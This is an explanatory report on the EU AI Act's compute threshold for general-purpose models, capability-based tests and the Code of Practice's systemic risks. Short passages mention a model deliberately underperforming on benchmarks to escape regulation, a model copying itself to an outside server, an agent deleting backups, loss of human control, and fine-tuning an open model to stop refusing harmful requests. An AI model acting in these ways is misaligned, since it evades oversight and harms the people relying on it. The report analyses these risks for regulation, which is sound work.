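For many large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. During training, the model processes each token and predicts the next, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

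Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, and the presumption would apply even at the lower end, about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula does not suit every design, so a provider may instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes training achieves half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

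Providers have more room for judgement in deciding which operations to include. They must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training stages. They must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. If a company generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find those ten.

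Compute used for evaluations does not count toward the threshold, nor does compute used for experiments that only teach the engineers something. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, a technique in which a new model learns to imitate another one. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on training a large model and another 2 × 10^24 on distilling a smaller one from it. The smaller model may have much of the large one's ability, but its counted compute can be below the threshold of 10^25. However, counting the parent's training in full would put every small model distilled from one that large above the threshold, however weak it was.

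### When another company modifies the model

The count also determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification is a third of the original training compute, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the company instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

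A company that exceeds this level becomes the provider of a new model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. Further training by the original provider does not create a new model, because the Commission treats everything after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

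The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach a third of the original compute. The fraction is a sensible guide to whether a company has added a lot of new knowledge or skill, but a much weaker guide to danger. Training an open model to stop refusing harmful requests takes very little compute but can make misuse much easier. Because the fraction is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a change had significantly altered the systemic risk. Experts working for the Commission's in-house research service have proposed judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead.

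### How well compute tracks capability

*Recital 111* of the AI Act calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says that the threshold should change with technology. Compute is a practical measure because providers can estimate it before training, and officials can check that single number against the chips used and their running time. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, at least when their developers used similar methods and data.

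However, training methods improve over time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in one year and about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in two.

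About seven months after that, the requirement would fall below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative level for any general-purpose model. The estimate is an average and may not hold for every skill. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the requirement would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, well below the threshold for systemic risk.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a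 model learns from feedback on its answers. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

These figures show that the gap between leading models and the 10^25 FLOP threshold may be small, though not that any leading model has fallen below it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

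The price of using models has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science test at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 750th of the price.

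The cost in that example fell faster than the average, which Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts at about 47% per quarter since 2023. These are the costs of running a model, not training it, so they do not directly test the threshold. They matter because a cheaper model can make the same skill available to many more people, or let one person use it thousands of times, without changing the training compute that regulators count.

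The threshold can therefore err in two ways. As chips improve and budgets grow, more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption covers models far behind the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods allow very capable models to stay below the threshold. Raising it would reduce the first error but increase the second. At 10^26 FLOP, for example, the presumption would no longer have covered most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

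Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary through delegated acts, which update parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the 27 July 2026 version of the Act. Changing the number alone will not solve the problem, because any single figure involves a trade-off between the same two errors. Compute is more useful as an early signal of which models officials should examine.

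### Measuring capability directly

In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by external experts on how to classify models. The studies represent the experts' views, not the Commission's. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), would classify models by testing what they can do instead of by how much compute was used to train them.

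One proposal is to combine several benchmarks into a single score. The suggested benchmarks cover general knowledge, advanced science, mathematics and programming, along with longer tasks in software and machine learning. Their weights would come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results along which models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this combination can serve as a rough measure of general capability.

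The weights below come from four benchmarks and more than 30 models. To calculate a model's score, the regulator writes each benchmark result as a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that benchmark's weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Advanced science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
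| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

The regulator would choose a reference model at the border of the class and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 0.99. Suppose another model gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval. Its score is about 0.87, which is below the threshold. If it got 50% on GPQA-diamond instead, its score would be about 1.04 and it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

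To save money, a provider would begin with MMLU-Pro and stop if its model scored below 65%. Other models would then take the science and mathematics tests, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed both would have to take the remaining, more expensive tests.

This approach measures improvements in data and algorithms that a count of operations misses. Unlike a count of operations, however, it could let a provider avoid regulation by making its model do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies' concern for their reputation to discourage this, because customers look at the same benchmarks. They would also forbid training on the test questions, and if the regulator got a better result than the provider using the provider's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

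Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and the price data support this. By mid-2026, a model costing a tiny fraction of a cent per question could score 75% on the science test, well above their illustrative minimum of 40%, so a threshold based on GPT-4o would now cover a great many cheap models.

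Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss can help forecast a model's strength, but it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, during which models learn much of what they can do in science and programming. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in what they let a user do.

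### When the frontier moves

Better tests would not settle which standard a model should meet. Hobbhahn and colleagues would raise the threshold as the best models improve, and note that some models would then drop out of the class. This is the moving target problem that Hacker and colleagues described.

The table tracks one hypothetical capability, such as expert help with growing a dangerous virus. The assumptions are that a developer needs 10^26 FLOP to reach it in 2026, that efficiency improves sixfold a year and that the most advanced models keep improving.

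| Year | Compute a new model needs for the capability | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Among the most advanced? | Can it still help someone grow the virus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Probably not | Yes |
| 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | No | No | Yes |

By 2028, a developer could release a new model with this capability without triggering the presumption, and the model would probably also fail the test of matching the most advanced models. Its help would be as dangerous as in 2026, unless society had found better defences.

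Conversely, the presumption still covers some older models that a comparison of capabilities would exclude. Llama 3.1 405B is far behind today's best models, but its training compute remains 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a model was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission but others have since overtaken it, Article 52 gives the provider no clear way to end its classification. The provider may submit a rebuttal with its notification, but the right to a later reassessment applies only to designated models.

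There are good reasons for a moving standard. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety rules gave theirs in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, because the Act concerns risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models, but the chairs clearly did not write the chapter for every provider whose models might soon exceed the threshold.

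Their remedies include a new threshold, a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and criteria based on capability. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. This would let the AI Office concentrate on models whose dangers nobody has yet had time to study. Once many free models have the same capability, imposing strict duties on one more provider may prevent little harm.

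That last argument becomes weaker when every provider can use it. If fifty companies offer the same dangerous help, each can truthfully say that its model makes little difference, and nobody has to reduce the risk they create together. An absolute test would avoid this problem by checking whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, whatever other models can do. Its threshold would change only if the danger changed, for example because hospitals had an effective treatment for the virus.

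Another Joint Research Centre study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), supports part of this idea. Vanschoren argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability tests with tests for particular harms. To limit costs, only models above a set capability level, or meant for high-risk fields, would undergo the demanding safety tests. That level would have to stay low, or the tests would miss the models that a purely relative standard leaves out.

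An absolute test also needs reliable measurements, which are not available for every harm. Vanschoren considers tests for cyberattacks fairly mature but those for harmful manipulation still at an early stage. A survey cited in the study counted 144 safety evaluations. Many cover only a narrow aspect of safety or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Fixed tests can also miss dangers that a skilled attacker would find, so Vanschoren wants human experts to probe the models as well.

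The two standards could work together: the moving one would determine who has to look for unfamiliar risks, and a short list of fixed tests would keep a model under supervision if it could still give serious help with a threat such as a biological weapon. The Commission could try to do this through designation, since Article 52 allows it to update the criteria in Annex XIII. But a delegated act cannot change the definition of systemic risk, which ties the risk to high-impact capabilities. A provider could therefore challenge the designation of a model that is dangerous but no longer advanced, and only an amendment by the legislators would remove the doubt about whether such a designation is lawful.

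### How many models are in the class

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither such a list nor an official count of notified or designated models appears to be public. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives no number either, but mentions that the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, had only recently held its first meeting.

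The AI Office's first formal requests for information give a rough idea of how many companies it supervises. The office sent them on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

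That figure includes providers of ordinary general-purpose models, so it cannot be used to check the chairs' estimate of 5 to 15. Without the list, companies that build products on these models also cannot check with an official source whether a particular model is in the class, and have to rely on its provider to tell them.

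## Which risks the EU names, and what the Union's security covers

Recital 110 of the AI Act and the Code of Practice name specific dangers, such as weapons and hacking, but the Act's definition of systemic risk does not. The Code names four that every signatory must assess and a longer list that signatories must consider but may rule out.

### What Recital 110 lists

Recital 110, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives an open-ended list of systemic risks. It includes major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety. It also includes harm to democratic processes and to "public and economic security", and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself.

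The recital then lists eight concerns that it attributes to "international approaches". The table adds an example of each concern and shows where the final Code places that concern.

| Concern in Recital 110 | Example | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, and control problems when a model departs from human intent | An AI agent told to cut storage costs deletes a company's backups | Control problems come under loss of control; misuse runs through the other specified risks |
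| CBRN weapons | A model helps someone obtain the ingredients of a nerve agent | Specified risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | A model finds an unknown flaw in an email program and writes code to exploit it | Specified risk |
| Tool use, including control of physical systems | A model connected to a waterworks changes the chlorine dose | Source of risk |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | A model copies its parameters to a rented server | Part of loss of control |
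| Bias and discrimination | A model ranks job applicants lower because of their names | Example to consider |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | A model works out who wrote an anonymous post | Examples to consider; large-scale manipulation is a specified risk |
| A chain reaction that affects a city, a field of activity or a community | A power cut stops trains, payments and water pumps | Contributing characteristic |

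The entries differ in kind. Discrimination is a harm. Self-replication harms nobody by itself, but it could prevent people from shutting down every copy of a dangerous model. A chain reaction is a way for harm to spread.

The Code separates these elements. One appendix lists types of risk, another describes what makes a risk systemic, and another lists sources of risk, such as the ability to control physical systems or a tendency to deceive. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that many of the listed capabilities also matter for beneficial uses, and that a model with them does not necessarily pose a systemic risk.

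### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code's five types of risk are the five areas of harm named in Article 3(65), including public health and society as a whole. Under these headings, Samwald and colleagues give examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power.

The first of the four specified risks, CBRN, is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, so it includes unintended harm. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

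Cyber offence is one of the specified risks, unlike privacy, which is on the longer list. For cyber offence, a provider has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, gather outside information, test the model, estimate the risk and decide before release whether it is acceptable. It must do this even if it is convinced that its model is bad at hacking.

For privacy, the provider first decides whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It considers what it knows about its own model and similar ones, past incidents, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the scientific panel has published or sent to it. If it concludes that the model reveals personal data about as often as older models do, the risk is not specific to those capabilities, and the provider can stop without writing a scenario or running a test. If it finds that the model is much better than older ones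 at identifying people from small pieces of information, it gives privacy the same full treatment as cyber offence.

The provider therefore makes the first decision about every risk outside the four, and it has a financial interest in a short list. The Code limits this freedom a little. Signatories accept that precaution matters most where the scientific data do not allow a complete assessment, and that they should consider how quickly people are adopting models and the models are improving. The AI Office could cite both points against a provider that had ruled out a risk for lack of evidence.

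Being one of the four named risks does not determine how thoroughly a risk is assessed. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, providers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. They use different methods and baselines, so officials find it hard to compare companies' results.

### From six risks to four

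The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six main risks, four of which were kept. The other two were the automated use of models for AI research and large-scale discrimination, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, by the law firm DLA Piper. *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that signatories would have had to base their risk assessment on this list. Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* adds that the entry on discrimination covered only illegal forms.

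| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Main list | Main list | Specified risks |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | "For potential consideration" | Example that signatories must draw on |

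The drafters moved automated AI research from its own entry into loss of control because a model that does AI research on its own could produce further powerful models without adequate safeguards. They moved discrimination to a second list, alongside privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, sexual images of children, and intimate images made or shared without consent.

Oliver and colleagues made the main list shorter because they wanted to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities and thought that other laws dealt better with some of the rest. They mentioned the Act's own rules for AI systems, the DSA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's main privacy law, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest online companies. They also did not want to fix a list while so much about the technology was uncertain.

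The wording of the four risks also changed. The March 2025 version covered manipulation only if it led people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and it gave large-scale fraud as an example. The final definition also covers manipulation that changes people's beliefs, and it no longer mentions fraud. A campaign that convinces millions of people that officials rigged an election now fits the definition even if nobody can show that it changed any votes.

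### Who objected

Civil society groups protested against the third draft within weeks. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* describes how the Code's second tier of risks, which had been there from the start, went from "additional" to "optional". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, also objected to downgrading risks to fundamental rights.

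The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, made the most detailed case in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), which argues that the other laws leave gaps. The DSA's duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The DMA contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. Under the GDPR, regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data at all.

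The rules for high-risk AI systems also have a gap. Suppose the model inside a hospital's emergency tool underrates pain when patients describe it in a regional dialect. The tool's supplier has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, and a bias inside the model may not be one of them. If someone builds the same model into a product that is not high-risk, no one has to check for the bias.

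CDT also noticed that, under the third draft, a company could have had to report a harm it was never required to look for. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

These are good reasons to want model providers to examine discrimination, but they do not show that the Act already requires it. CDT complained that the draft added a condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. That condition is already in Article 3(65), so CDT needs evidence that the risk of discrimination is significantly higher in the most advanced models.

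CDT did offer evidence of this sort, citing 2024 research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who use it. If that pattern held for today's models and for European languages, discrimination could meet the condition. But the finding is old for this field and concerns one dialect, so a provider would have to repeat the test on its own model.

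*Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, responded to the drafters' other arguments. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. One argument for the shorter list was that it matched safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. If they are right, the Code risked repeating the same omissions.

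The letter also reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, together with representatives of the Spanish presidency of the Council, had written to the Commission on 25 March 2025, rejecting the narrow reading of systemic risk. Their view deserves attention because they took part in the negotiations, but a court interprets the text the legislators adopted, and a letter written a year later carries much less weight.

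The final Code partly addressed the critics' objections. Discrimination did not return to the main list, but signatories now "will draw upon" the longer list, which the third draft had offered only for "potential consideration". The drafters also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS called the result more balanced than the earlier drafts, but still thought that the drafters had put companies' interests first.

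### Public, economic and national security

"Security" has three meanings in this area, and which authority is responsible depends on the meaning. Suppose a group uses a frontier model to find flaws in an electricity company's control software, then cuts off power to three million people for two days.

| Kind of security | Where it appears in the AI Act | What it concerns in the attack | Who has to act |
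|---|---|---|---|
| Public security | Definition of systemic risk, Article 3(65) | Hospitals, emergency lines and water pumps lose power | The model's provider, under the AI Office's supervision |
| Economic security | Recital 110 | Factories close, and only one foreign company can supply replacement parts | The provider, if its own process identifies the risk as systemic |
| National security | Article 2(3), as a limit on the Act | A foreign government ordered the attack to weaken the country | The member state's government, intelligence services and armed forces |

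The Act does not define public security, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the term in disputes about trade between member states. In *Campus Oil* (1984), the Court accepted that an interruption of petroleum supplies could seriously affect public security, because a country's institutions and essential services depend on them. The same reasoning applies to electricity. The Code's definition of cyber offence also mentions critical infrastructure, so every signatory must consider an attack on the electricity supply.

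Article 3(65) does not mention economic security, but damage to the economy can still count because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. The Act does not define the term either, but the EU's June 2023 economic security strategy gives an idea of what officials mean by it. The strategy covers fragile supply chains, threats to critical infrastructure, leaks of sensitive technology, and the use of economic dependence as a weapon. The Code lists economic security only as an example, so a provider may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

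National security is different because it limits the AI Act's scope. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it "the sole responsibility of each Member State", so Article 2(3) of the Act leaves the states' powers over it untouched. Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the country's army used an AI system built only for defence to trace the attackers, the Act would not apply to it.

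The exclusion does not exempt the provider of a frontier model, because it depends on what a system is for, not on who misuses a model or how badly. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public has to assess the risk that it will be used to attack power grids, whether the likely attacker is a criminal gang or a foreign army. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about laws that made telecoms companies keep their customers' data. It held that a government cannot set EU law aside merely by invoking national security.

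The division does affect what officials know. A member state's intelligence service may learn that a hostile state is using a particular model to prepare attacks. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the member state withhold this information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The AI Office could therefore supervise a provider without the most important evidence of how people are misusing its model.

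### Dependence on foreign models

In September 2026, a group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers published a plan that treats security more broadly, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026). The plan names three threats that Europe shares with the rest of the world: cyberattacks and biological attacks carried out with AI, and loss of control over AI systems. It also warns that, even if the world dealt with all three, the wealth and strategic leverage from powerful AI could accumulate outside Europe.

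The shared threats closely match three of the Code's four specified risks, but this is not independent confirmation, because some of the same people worked on both documents. Daniel Privitera was the strategy's editorial lead and a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio contributed to both. Schnitzer and colleagues left AI's effects on the information ecosystem out of their scope, along with military AI and the environment, but called these questions important and urgent, so the absence of manipulation does not mean that the group thinks it harmless.

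trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that the group fears the EU will become irrevocably dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Europe has about 5% of the world's data centre capacity for AI and that the strategy's target is 15% by 2030. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German government's council of economic advisers, put the investment needed for data centres at about €1.3 trillion. Because a European frontier model would also be extremely expensive, the strategy concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models.

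Other advisers share the concern. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises a report to which more than 100 experts contributed. They wanted the EU to be better able to choose and control the frontier models it uses, although the report does not state the Commission's official position. In November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement by the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, recommended reducing strategic dependencies. Worry about access to foreign models also motivated the Commission's July 2026 cybersecurity action plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

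Dependence only partly fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. If a foreign government ordered a provider to cut off its European customers overnight, hospital tools, coding assistants and thousands of other products would stop working. The impact on the market would be significant and would spread along the value chain.

The difficulty is again the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". If firms could immediately switch to an older or a European model, the loss would have little to do with advanced capabilities. The AI Office's experts thought weaker models were an imperfect substitute for frontier models, which supports the view that the loss does depend on those capabilities. Even so, the immediate cause of the harm would be a government's order, not something the model can do.

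A provider could also do little about it. It might promise customers a notice period or keep a copy of the model in a European data centre, but it could not overrule its own government. Schnitzer and colleagues worry about a slower problem, a loss of bargaining power over many years. This loss would arise across the market as a whole, so no provider would find it by testing its own model.

The Code leaves the question slightly more open than this suggests. Its final text drops the stability of the financial system from the third draft's examples and adds economic security and the concentration of power. A signatory therefore has to consider both additions, though it may decide that neither is systemic for its model. Investment and trade policy are better suited to the larger problem, since the Act cannot make a foreign company offer its best model in Europe.

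### How other lists compare

Researchers and legislators elsewhere have chosen different sets of risks. The 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues is very broad, with categories that include control, security, discrimination, the economy, the environment, harm to non-humans, and warfare, even though the Act excludes military systems. Such a broad list helps researchers avoid overlooking risks, but a company could hardly test thoroughly for everything on it.

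The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and governments from around the world support, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The February 2026 edition lists only effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic. It places cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Three of the EU's four specified risks, and most of the fourth, therefore fall outside the report's systemic group. The previous edition had counted privacy and the environment as systemic, and critics of the Code cited this in objecting to its third draft.

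California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, does not use the word and defines "catastrophic risk" with numbers. The risk must be that a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

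| Risk | Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Always assessed | Malicious use (biological and chemical) | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Always assessed | Malicious use | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Malfunction | Covered |
| Manipulation | Always assessed | Malicious use | Not listed |
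| Discrimination | Assessed if the provider identifies it as systemic | No chapter of its own | Not listed |
| Effects on jobs | Not named | Systemic risk | Not listed |

Because their wording differs, the Code and SB 53 could treat the attack on the power grid differently. The Code requires the provider to assess the risk because its model could make such attacks easier. Under SB 53, the attack would probably not count if people chose the target and directed each step, even if it caused $5 billion in damage. It would count if they gave the model a general goal and left it to break in alone.

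Numbers make the Californian test easier to apply, but they also create strict cutoffs. An incident that injures nobody and destroys $900 million of property falls below the threshold, and so do a hundred separate attacks that each cause $50 million in damage. The European definition could cover the hundred attacks together, but it leaves companies and officials to argue about what "significant" means.

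## Why the same capability brings both benefit and hazard

A dual-use capability is a skill that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses, such as certain chemicals and machine tools.

Biologists adopted the term "dual use" after Australian researchers reported in 2001 that a mousepox virus they had altered to make mice infertile killed even vaccinated animals. In 2004, a US expert committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended that specialists review such experiments in advance. In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked the scientists to leave out their methods, but in 2012 it supported publishing revised papers.

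Governments have also tried to restrict software and information. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount two American cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. US officials limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive later rolled back the limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have banned any description of bomb-making on the internet. The final law covers only people who knowingly aid a crime.

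The dual-use argument about general-purpose models has five steps:

1. Training gives models general skills.
2. Useful and harmful tasks draw on the same skills.
3. Developers cannot remove the harmful use without losing much of the useful one.
4. Wide access gives the skill to some people who would misuse it, and to AI agents that make mistakes.
5. Progress in usefulness therefore raises systemic risk, unless defences improve too.

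Any of these statements can be true in one field and false in another. For example, the argument could hold for cyberattacks but be much weaker for a danger that depends on a few specialised facts.

### Skills that improve together

Software offers clear evidence that useful and harmful skills overlap. In April 2026, Anthropic published tests of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on roughly 7,000 entry points in software projects. Anthropic graded the results in five tiers, with complete control of the program at the top. Two of its older models each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest tier and about 100 at the next, and reached the middle tier only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers and took full control of ten programs that had all available security updates.

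Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The company attributed the result to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made the model much better at repairing flaws. That is plausible, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require working out what the program does with unexpected input.

The same kind of skill also lets models build software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. By July 2026, the best model had scored 56%.

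The overlap extends beyond software. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different tests rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.73 overall and 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. These figures partly reflect the choice of models, since a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Even so, a developer that improves a model's mathematics can expect its programming to improve too.

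A model's knowledge with harmful uses also tends to increase with its general capability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, covering topics close to dangerous ones but not the most sensitive details. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on these questions with a measure of their general capability and found correlations of 87.5% for biosecurity, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity.

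The models in that comparison are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a crude measure. On the biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A high score also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

A model's ability to cause harm can grow without its behaviour becoming worse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.16 between capability and misaligned behaviour across 40 models. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which organisation made them. Developers therefore have considerable influence over how a model tends to behave, even if much less over which skills come with a better model.

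The benefits are easier to see in individual tasks than in economic statistics. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American economy in 2026: average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures show no sudden boom, but they omit part of the benefit. If a user pays one euro for an analysis that used to cost 100, gross domestic product includes only the one euro. AI prices have fallen so fast that the unrecorded benefit could be large. AI also helps scientists, for example in designing new proteins, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much general-purpose models add to research overall.

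### Refusals and restricted access

Developers have several ways to block harmful uses of a capability without removing it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) distinguishes changes to the model, such as filtering its training data, from controls on its use, such as monitoring and restricted access.

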